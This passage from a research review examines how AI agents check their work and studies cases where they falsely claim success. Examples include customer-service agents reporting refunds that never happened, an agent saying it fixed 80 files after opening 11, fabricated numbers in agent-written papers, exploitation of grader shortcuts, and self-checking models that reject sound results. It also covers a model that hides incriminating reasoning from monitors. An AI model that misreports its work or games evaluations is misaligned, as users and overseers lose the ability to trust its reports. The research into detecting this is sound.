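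Models that acted on the warning mostly abstained. With permission, the open models answered "cannot be determined" in 76.8% of runs with a fault, and correct counts fell from 16.4% to 5.0%. The share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across individual models. Dip and colleagues got more consistent results by having the scaffold withhold any count that failed the test, which reduced wrong answers to 1.7% on average and at most 4% for any open model. These rates apply to faults the test can detect. On six kinds of fault devised afterwards, the scaffold, run without a model, still let through wrong counts in 24.5% of cases.

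When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency test themselves, wrong answers fell to about 4%. But the models' accuracy on tasks with no fault dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they rejected good results.

Yang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes questioned a false result but still reported it. In some reasoning traces, the agent stated the right answer before giving the user the false one. Agents rarely warned users of the conflict. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of a set of arithmetic problems unaided, but when a code executor returned false results, the model adopted them on 60.2% of the problems it could solve.

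### Reasoning models and false results

Some of these experiments compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, but their results conflict. Kraishan compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a thinking Qwen3 model with a non-thinking one. The reasoning versions treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. This gap was largest for Qwen3, at 67.5% with thinking and 84.0% without. However, the reasoning versions changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and both groups recovered from faults about equally often.

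Yang and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3. At both sizes they tested, the thinking version adopted fewer plausible false results from each of the three tools. In the larger model, the adoption rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% with web search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with the code executor.

The two studies may conflict largely because they measured different things. Kraishan's judge read what the agent said after a tool result, so a model that noticed a problem and changed course without saying so would count as having missed it. His comparison also pools all the faults, most of which produced an error message. Yang and colleagues looked at the final answer, which favors a thinking model because it knows more of the answers itself. But even on arithmetic problems that both versions could solve alone, the larger thinking model adopted false results half as often as its non-thinking counterpart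 (17.0% against 34.0%). The advantage disappeared when the false claim came from another language model's summary of a document.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from the same four agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the agents admit that they lacked the data, but not to obtain it.

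None of these results establish that self-checking transfers from math and code, because the paired models may also differ in other training. Removing the reasoning step tests how reasoning affects a task, but not what the model learned from earlier rewards. *The Reasoning Trap* varied the training, but it measured tool hallucination rather than whether models believe false results.

There is some reason to expect little transfer, because practising math with a Python interpreter gives a model almost no practice at deciding when a tool is wrong. The interpreter's output is reliable, so when the model disagrees with it, the mistake is usually in the model's reasoning or its program. Even so, *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports that when models solved math problems with tools, they sided with their own reasoning in over half of the conflicts. By contrast, *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found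 that agents adopted a fallible classifier's output almost wholesale, and that stronger models did so even more.

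## How often do agents report a task done when it is not?

In one large set of customer-service tests, agents wrongly reported success in about 6% of all runs, or just over a third of the failed runs. The rate depends heavily on the model and the task, and possibly on whether anyone else can see the result. Some of the newest models more often make the opposite mistake, describing finished work as unfinished.

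### Shares of failures and shares of tasks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 trajectories from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, covering eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In this benchmark, agents handle customer requests for an airline, a retailer or a telecom company, and another language model plays the customer. After each conversation, a program compares the final environment state with the correct one, but the agent doesn't see the result. In a typical false success, an airline agent tells the customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

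Advani sorted the 1,730 failed trajectories by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. A message counted as a false success if it had a phrase such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", as an honest failure if it had one such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human", and as ambiguous if it had both kinds or neither. A person who read 200 of the trajectories agreed with 91.5% of the labels, although this check left out the ambiguous cases.

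| Domain | Trajectories | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of all trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47–48% | 10–11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6% |

The 45% is a share of the airline tasks the agents failed. They failed 393 of their 1,797 airline tasks and falsely claimed success in about 177 of those failures, or about one in ten of all airline tasks.

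A customer who has just read such a message needs a different figure, the chance that a report of success is false. If an agent fails a share f of its tasks, reports a share s of those failures as successes, and reports every real success correctly, that chance is s·f / (s·f + 1 − f). For the airline tasks, f is 22% and s is 45%, so about 11% of the reports of success are false. An agent with the same s that failed 70% of its tasks would be wrong in about half of its reports of success.

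The phrase search counts failed tasks in which the agent claimed to have done something, even if that claim was true. For example, if an agent cancels a reservation that the airline's rules don't allow it to cancel, the task fails even though "your reservation has been cancelled" is accurate.

### Wrong changes that produce no error

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this kind of failure on the airline tasks. The airline's cancellation tool cancels any reservation that exists, even when the policy in the agent's instructions forbids it. An agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, attempted each of 50 tasks five times and failed about 70% of the runs. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up in the wrong state although no tool had returned an error.

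Reddy and colleagues didn't count what the agent told its customers, so the 78% isn't a rate of false success, but it helps explain why an agent might mistakenly report that it has finished. The tool accurately confirmed a change that the agent should never have made, whereas the altered tools in the experiments on silent errors returned false results. The agent can therefore discover the mistake only by comparing the change with the written policy.

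These violations probably account for only part of the false successes that Advani counted. The retail tools reject many forbidden changes with an error, yet false successes made up about the same share of failures in the retail tasks as in the airline tasks. A retail agent can still return the wrong item or complete only half of a request without breaking any rule that the tools enforce.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. They placed a program between the agent and the database to check each proposed change against the policy and block forbidden ones. With four rules in place, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. Almost all of the gain came from the rule on cancellations. In an audit, all 161 of its blocks were correct. A rule on baggage was correct in only 2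 of 42 cases. On a task in which the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation, the program raised the agents' successes from at most 1 run in 16 to all 16.

GPT-5.2 started with a higher success rate, 61.2%, which rose to 71.6% with the program. The program blocked at least one change in 43 of its 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because they didn't repeat it and the margin of error for the increase reaches almost to zero. The approach also works only for rules that a program can check against the database, which excludes a rule such as "offer compensation where appropriate".

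### Customers who can see the result

False successes were rare in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has a phone to repair. The customer can check the phone independently, so an agent that wrongly announces a repair may hear at once that it still doesn't work. In the airline and retail tasks, by contrast, only the agent can change the database.

Advani suggests that this independent check reduces false success but doesn't claim to have shown it. Only one of the benchmark's three domains, telecom, has such a check. That domain produced only 15 false successes, and it also differs from the other two in other ways. For example, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) note in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* that the agent is supposed to transfer the customer on 20 of the telecom tasks. Agents may therefore be quicker to transfer customers in telecom, and the phrase search counts a transfer as an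 honest failure.

The phrases also suit refunds and bookings better than repairs. If an agent falsely said "your data connection is working again", the statement would match none of them, and Advani's method would classify the case as ambiguous. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the telecom share would be about 21%, less than half the airline figure.

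Some further evidence comes from a version of the telecom tasks with no customer, where the agent works alone and calls a function named "done" to end the run. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent called the function after measuring a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, though the task required at least 200. Depending on the model, up to 63 of the 114 tasks ended with the goal unmet. This fits Advani's explanation, since the domain is the same and only the customer is missing. But some of the models were different, and the study didn't compare the two versions to test the idea.

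### Agents that write "success" or "fail"

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Hidden tests then check the state of the apps. Agents reported "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they gave a status.

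The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2023 and 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. They also failed most of these tasks, which made their reports of success unreliable. By Advani's counts, the agents wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, and about 71% of those reports were false. All 454 reports of failure were correct.

The 75.8% figure covers only two of the four scaffolds in the published data. In the other two, agents reported a status in 2,602 runs, and it was "success" every time. Advani left those runs out because a status that never varies can't reflect an agent's assessment of its work.

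Many of the agents that falsely reported success seem never to have attempted the required change. The clearest sign of a false success was a series of calls that only read data, such as several requests for the same list of payments, followed by the final report. Agents that failed without claiming success more often tried repeatedly to place an order. Counting every read as a check would therefore have made some of the agents that falsely reported success look careful.

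Agents falsely reported success in 88.2% of their failures on easy tasks and 70.1% of their failures on the hardest ones. On the easy tasks, they made an average of 23 calls before falsely reporting success and 37 before admitting failure. Those that falsely reported success may have stopped sooner because the task looked simple. But agents fail less often on easy tasks, so these shares don't mean that an agent is more likely to mislead a user about an easy task than about a hard one.

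### Judging from the transcript

A company with no hidden grader for its live conversations might ask another language model to find the false successes in the transcripts. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service trajectories, measuring how often each gave a false success a higher suspicion score than a true one. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best of the five models scored 0.64.

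That judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached this score when Advani removed the agent's last message. It scored 0.576 with the message included, which suggests that the confident wording misled it. Giving Sonnet the full task specification didn't solve the problem either, as it scored 0.632. An agent that checks its work by rereading the conversation may have the same difficulty, since it sees the same tool results and confident statements as the judge.

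A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies did much better, with a score of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If human reviewers read the 10% of transcripts that it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of those transcripts would be false alarms. The classifier's score also fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It picks up patterns that tend to accompany false success in one setting, so it can help reviewers choose which transcripts to read, but it can't replace querying the database.

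### Agents that finish without noticing

An agent can also complete a task and fail to detect that it has. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark designed to distinguish this error from failure at the task itself. A model controls an agent in a simulated house and receives only the agent's first-person view, with no feedback on whether an action worked. It must end each episode with a report, such as "success", "fail" or the state of a lamp, and a program compares the report with the hidden state of the house.

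VIGIL measures W, the share of episodes in which the goal holds at the end, and B, the share in which the goal holds and the agent also reports the result correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it never submitted a report and mostly kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

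Other models reported success too readily. GPT-5.4 falsely reported success in 54.0% of episodes and correctly reported it in 24.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the figures were 69.9% and 21.1%. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress toward the goal.

It is unclear from behavior alone whether these agents believed they had succeeded or reported success to end the episode. When Chen and colleagues told the agents when an object was out of reach or an obstacle blocked the path, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points. Its correct reports rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its episodes ended with no report. With the same information, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct reports rose by 13 points.

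Agents that work with text and databases usually get clearer feedback than a camera view provides, so these rates don't apply to them. The two mistakes still call for different remedies in any setting. An agent that is more reluctant to report success might make fewer false reports, but it could also be more likely to keep working after it has finished.

### Whether reasoning protects against false success

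Advani concludes that reasoning ability does not protect against false reports of success, mainly because Qwen3-Max-Thinking reported success in 79% of its failures on τ²-bench, the highest share of the eight models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 13%. The two Claude models were near 30–35%, and the Gemini and GLM models near 40–50%. When Qwen falsely reported success, its reasoning was long, averaging 1,274 characters. It tended to infer that the requested action should have worked and then report success to the customer without checking the database.

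One such model is enough to show that training a model to reason doesn't guarantee truthful reports, but it can't show that the training has no effect or makes reports less truthful. Qwen3-Max-Thinking and GPT-5.2 can both reason before they act, so the difference between 13% and 79% isn't a difference between models with and without reasoning. The two models also come from different developers and may differ in much besides reasoning, and each percentage is a share of that model's own failures.

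The comparison shows that a high rate isn't inevitable for current models. The hand check of the labels makes differences in wording an unlikely explanation for the 66-point gap. Something in how developers build or configure these agents must matter a great deal, though we can't tell from the comparison what it is.

VIGIL compares two versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B. The thinking version reached the goal in 30.7% of episodes, against 39.2% for the ordinary version, but it correctly reported 86% of the goals it reached, compared with 48%. This suggests that reasoning helps somewhat, although a model that reports success more readily would also score higher on this measure. Wang and colleagues compared reasoning modes in scripted tasks and found that turning reasoning on changed the kinds of reporting mistakes models made but did not clearly reduce the number. In the earlier experiment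 with faulty tools, agents fabricated more answers without step-by-step reasoning.

Together, the closer comparisons give more reason to expect a modest benefit than harm, but none of them varied the amount of math and code training.

### Reports during the task

Wang and colleagues tested what agents report at each stage of the work. They told agents on the telecom tasks to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program replayed the conversation up to each message and worked out the correct tag from the environment state. The agents didn't see the correct tags.

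GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable tag in more than 90% of messages before they acted and in 87–89% after the task was complete, but in only about 6–12% in between. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of the task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already passed, and the other 10–18% were premature claims that the task was "completed".

The newest models in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, chose the right tag in 74–100% of messages while the task was partly done, but in only 48–64% once it was complete. All their wrong tags after completion named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 726 of its messages in the middle of a task, so it never claimed completion too early there, but it was right in only 48.1% of its 135 messages after completion. These figures for Astra leave out the penalty for a formatting error,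 for which the strict scoring program gave it zero throughout.

Some of this caution may be sensible. An agent that has repaired a phone might wait for the customer to confirm that it works before calling the job complete, and one that has handed the customer to a human might not regard the problem as solved. Telecom is also where Advani found very few false successes, so the newest models might still make premature claims about refunds and bookings.

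In a separate test with 12 scripted scenarios and eight models, the agent's own status marker decided when the run stopped. A premature claim of completion ended only 1.6% of runs, while a missing marker ended 22.7%. Because the 1.6% is a share of all runs, it can be compared with the 10% for airline tasks but not with the 45%. The task completion rate was still 13 percentage points lower with this setup than with one that didn't use the marker. The difference may come partly from the extra instructions about markers, which only one group received.

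The rate of false claims also depends on how an agent understands its job. Wang and colleagues removed a tool that agents needed for the remaining step and told them that another system was responsible for that step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was equally unfinished in both cases. Many agents may have meant that their own part was complete, but a customer who read "completed" would still be misinformed.

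### What developers have found

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks", such as modifying code that didn't exist (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*).

Nolan also reports a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to examine and correct. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of a single case, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. A scaffold could have easily caught the false claim by counting the files that the agent opened.

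The developers' findings on their newest models concern honesty and misbehavior more broadly. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. An agent with the same tendency might report a repair as successful when it only suspected so, but confidence about answers isn't a direct measure of claims about finished work. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi summarizes the earlier model's system card as showing improved honesty across the board, especially in agent work.

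Instructions can also push a model toward false statements. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. If an operator tells an agent to assure every customer that their problem is solved, the agent could say so even when it isn't.

In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misaligned behavior in general, so the result doesn't show whether false reports of completion became rarer. OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning,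 which could make it harder to tell whether the model knew a report was false.

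## What is known about work that no program can grade?

Little is known about how agents check work that no program can grade. Researchers have asked people to judge code and research papers written by agents, but most scored only the finished work and didn't measure how the agents had checked it. The few studies of checking suggest that agents often find serious problems and carry on anyway.

### How gradable tasks may bias the evidence

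Most agent benchmarks use automatic tests because they are reusable and give quick results, according to *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. Human judgment is much slower. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covered only two research questions because an expert needed days to grade each paper. For most of the rates given so far, therefore, the evaluator had an automatic grader but the agent did not.

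Evaluating agents on tasks that come with many tests probably makes them look better at checking than they are in open-ended work. Such tasks need a definite outcome, which the agent can also use to decide what to check. METR suspects that software issues with many tests are more clearly scoped than ordinary ones. An agent asked for a useful market report, however, first has to decide what would make the report wrong.

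Gradable tasks also resemble the tasks that models train on with RLVR, and METR expects models to do better on them for this reason.

Agents may also guess what the grader will test. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyzes 252 solutions to AI research and development tasks and finds that 16 (6.3%) exploited shortcuts specific to the evaluation. Only three contained a novel approach. The analysis used the best of three attempts at each task, which may have favored shortcuts because they raise scores. Still, an agent that can anticipate a grader can also check its work for what it expects the grader to test, and this skill doesn't help when a person will judge the work.

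The size of the bias is unknown. To find it, researchers would have to measure an agent's checking the same way on both kinds of work.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

In a 2025 study, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed all of the developers' tests, which it never saw, in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code. Even for code that passed the tests, they estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make it acceptable.

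The review measured final quality, but one of its criteria comes close to measuring whether the agent checked its work. In 14 of the 15 runs, the agent hadn't written adequate tests for major parts of its code, though it may have tested those parts in other ways.

METR (2026) later ran a larger study with four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, most of which had passed the hidden tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. After this adjustment, about half of the model-written changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to accept.

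The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor code quality. An agent can find the first two faults by running more tests, but to judge quality it has to compare its code with the project's conventions. METR measured only the final result, so we can't tell whether the agents attempted this comparison. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

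The tests seldom failed valid changes. When the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. Hidden tests will therefore tend to overstate pass reliability if the standard is a project's approval. However, the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current agents may do better. The agents also could not revise their work after a review, although human developers usually can.

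### Research papers that the agents' own reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other asked for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors for each question. The trainer, the agent and the evaluator all lacked a program that could grade the results.

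The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the writing, the choice of data and experiments, and the lack of a substantial new contribution.

The agents had checked a great deal. A subagent, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form, reviewed their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms:

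| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | The choice of traits has no clear principle behind it | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personality traits | Counting typical words is a weak, possibly circular measure | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of style |
| Detector | A few failed attempts can't show that a detector is impossible | Failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage |
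| Detector | The proposed method mostly repeats earlier work | The method is off-the-shelf and weak |

The agents also caught factual errors. Five times, a subagent misreported or invented results, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught the problem each time. In the detector project, a repeat experiment seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

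The agents' main failure was in fixing flaws in their work. When a review criticized the foundations of a paper, they narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Neither agent dropped its approach and started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The task required them to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

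They also misjudged how serious the problems were. The subagent mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the worst flaws among many minor ones. When a lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight. They also missed that both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which any program could have checked.

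The agents were fairly candid in their reports, however. When they submitted drafts, they noted that their own reviewer had given them a "weak reject", and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The customer-service agents, by contrast, said they had issued refunds when they hadn't. The difference may be that a researcher can still publish a negative result, whereas a failed refund is of no use to the customer.

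Of the studies in which experts graded the work, this one examines checking most closely, but it gives no detection rate. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to obtain reviews, so the results don't show whether the agents would have done so unprompted. The subagent may also have rejected the drafts without recognizing what was wrong with them as a whole. A reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, and the study included no good papers to test for this.

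The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold produced similar failures, so the failures probably aren't specific to one model or scaffold. But two research questions are a very small sample.

### When people have to step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents doing research inside the company. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI also reports that agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January.

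OpenAI reported these figures itself, and they measure human help rather than how well agents check their work. OpenAI doesn't separate interventions that corrected an error from those that answered a question or changed the plan. If an agent found a flaw in its own work and asked a researcher what to do, the reply might count as an intervention even though the agent had checked well.

The figures may also leave out much of the work that is hardest to grade, because an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. The share of tasks that needed help might therefore be quite different for research whose result nobody could confirm.

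### Planting errors

Researchers can measure how well an agent checks its work without grading the whole result. They can plant a specific flaw in the task and see whether the agent finds it and changes its approach. They can also run the same task without the flaw to see whether the agent raises false alarms.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on industrial data analysis using two versions of the data, one that meets a condition the analysis depends on and one that doesn't. The agent should continue with the first and stop or change course with the second. For example, an agent that has to find out why a factory's parts vary in size must first test the measuring gauge, because an unreliable gauge makes the later analysis meaningless. By the industry standard, a gauge is acceptable if it contributes at most 30% of the variation in the study and can distinguish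 at least five categories.

Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of cases where they should have continued and 19% of cases where they shouldn't have. An agent that ignored its checks and always continued would score 100% and 0%. The hidden scoring program confirmed that agents had reported the correct test result in 272 of the cases where they shouldn't have continued, but they still took the wrong route in 201 of these (74%), usually by running the forbidden analysis after they had the result that ruled it out.

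The program counted running a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore asked experts to review a sample of reports from 11 agents, without telling them which agent had written each one. The reviews suggest that reports relied on invalid evidence in about 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped (interval 31% to 61%). This estimate is a better guide than the program's count to how often a reader would be misled.

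Agents may carry on because they treat finishing the analysis as required. When Peng and colleagues told them that justified stopping counted as completing the task, the top-ranked agent chose correctly in 79% of the cases where it shouldn't have continued, up from 23%. But it also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 agents still chose correctly in less than half of the cases where they shouldn't have continued.

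Planted errors bring back some of the bias of gradable tasks, because the researcher has to choose something that is definitely a flaw, such as a failed gauge test, which has a numerical threshold. A weak argument in a market report has no such threshold, so an agent that leaves it in might disagree with the researcher that it is a flaw.

### Comparing claims with the record of actions

Another method is to compare what an agent claims with the record of what it did. This works on real tasks, even when nobody can say whether the result is good. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence in the record.

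In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said that this ensured they would exist. It had no evidence that the code worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did.

The 37% includes any report with a wrong claim about a detail, even if the task succeeded, so it isn't a rate of false success. It also measures reporting more than checking. But the same comparison can show whether an agent ran the checks it claims to have run, and whether they covered as much as it says.

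Language models may be able to do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that reads the report and the record of the work that preceded it. The detector scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The language-model judges in Advani's customer-service study did poorly, but they had to decide whether the task had succeeded, which is a broader question than whether the record supports a claim.

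*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 scientific papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents had not done or numbers that contradicted the records.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A search for the number anywhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced results, so an agent that checked its paper this way would miss most of its mistakes.

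Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the text around a number matches the number's source. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but it approved only 23% of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were also traceable. Failing such a test is therefore a reason to recheck a number but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

Outsiders often can't make these comparisons because they don't have the records. Of the 24 research systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% come with published code, but only 38% include the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

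### Blind expert review

To estimate a detection rate without a grader, researchers could save an agent's first complete draft and ask experts to list its flaws, without telling them who wrote it or what the agent had noticed. They could then search the agent's log for each flaw. For example, if the experts list ten flaws and the agent found six and fixed one of those, its detection rate is 60% and its repair rate is 17%. Flaws that the experts miss would not count, so the true detection rate could be lower.

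Kirgis and colleagues came close to this by comparing the experts' criticisms with the agents' own reviews, but they used the final papers and their experts weren't blind. A better study would also include good drafts, to measure how often the agent's checks reject sound work.

Experts' judgments vary so much that several would have to review each draft. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Replacing the experts with a language model doesn't remove this problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model repeat the integrity check on 30 of the scientific papers, with the same instructions and scoring rules, and it passed twice as many as the original judge had.

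## Can agents be trained to check better, and does that training carry over?

Training can improve what agents do after their first complete attempt, and some of the benefit carries over to coding tasks unlike those they trained on. There is little evidence beyond coding. When researchers tested models trained this way in other fields, they mostly measured how many problems the models solved, not how well they checked their work.

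### Practice on the student's own mistakes

Because terminal agents missed many of their errors and repaired only about half of those they found, Luo and colleagues tried to train both skills with a method they call Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD). It uses a small "student" model, which they want to improve, and a stronger "teacher", GLM-5.2:

1. The student works on a terminal task until it has a candidate solution.
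2. The teacher takes over with the same history and the same environment state. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any error and check again.
3. A grader scores the final state, and the researchers keep only the runs that end correctly.
4. They delete the temporary instruction and train the student to imitate the teacher's part. The student's part remains as context, but the student doesn't learn to reproduce it.

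The trainer therefore has a grader, but neither model sees the grades during the task. Some of the student's candidates are already correct, and from those runs the student learns how to confirm a result and stop.

The temporary instruction requires the teacher to list the task's success conditions and count only evidence gathered after the last relevant change. The teacher must not take a test's expected result from the program it is testing. If a test fails, it has to find out whether the fault is in the work or in the test before it repairs anything.

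The usual alternative is full-trajectory distillation, in which the teacher does the whole task and the student imitates all of it. The student trains on checks of the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from its own. In the earlier database example, a stronger model might have used an existing library from the start, so its trajectory would contain neither a faulty address parser nor a test that exposes one. The teacher also makes fewer mistakes. On TerminalBench2.1, 45% of GLM-5.2's first candidates were right, compared with 12% for the smallest student, Qwen3.5-9B.

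Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on the same training tasks, with about 7,500 examples for each student. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Student | Training | TerminalBench2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.59 | 62.00 |
| | Whole teacher trajectories | 27.72 (+1.12) | 36.13 (−25.87) |
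| | SCVD | 36.33 (+9.74) | 59.80 (−2.20) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.44 | 70.53 |
| | Whole teacher trajectories | 55.06 (+8.61) | 64.13 (−6.40) |
| | SCVD | 63.30 (+16.85) | 72.73 (+2.20) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.20 | 65.73 |
| | Whole teacher trajectories | 45.32 (+7.12) | 53.47 (−12.27) |
| | SCVD | 49.81 (+11.61) | 70.00 (+4.27) |

The researchers tested the agents outside the training domain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software repositories, using a different scaffold. SCVD avoided the large losses that came from copying whole trajectories, but it raised scores by an average of only 1.4 points, compared with 12.7 on the terminal benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is also coding work that a program can grade, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help an agent with refunds or market reports. The researchers report how many of these problems the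 agents solved, but not how the agents checked their solutions.

The results on the terminal tasks show where the improvement came from. Averaged over the three students, SCVD raised the accuracy of first candidates by 5.5 points and the net gain after the first candidate by 7.2 points. Dividing the net gain by the share of first candidates that were wrong gives a rough estimate of the share of wrong first candidates that the agents corrected. By this estimate, the original models corrected about 24%, the models that copied whole trajectories about 29%, and the SCVD models about 35%. This is good evidence that the training improved more than the first candidates. But the estimate doesn't separate finding errors from fixing them, so the agents may have become better at either or both.

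On tasks that all versions could solve, the trained agents made 1.5% to 17.1% fewer tool calls than the original models but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text, so their improvement didn't come from running more commands. Longer reasoning may account for part of it, but probably doesn't explain their advantage over agents trained to copy whole trajectories, because those agents also wrote much more.

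Luo and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model writes the candidate. They trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B, each with candidates from a different model, and always trained only on the teacher's checks and repairs. Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of tasks when the candidates were its own, about 31.5% and 31.8% when they came from the two larger students, and 29.2% when they came from the teacher. The order fits their explanation, but scores varied by up to 5 points between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They didn't report how these four versions did on SWE-bench Verified. SCVD may have done less damage there because it trains on a smaller part of each trajectory, regardless of which model wrote the candidate.

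### Rewards for working code

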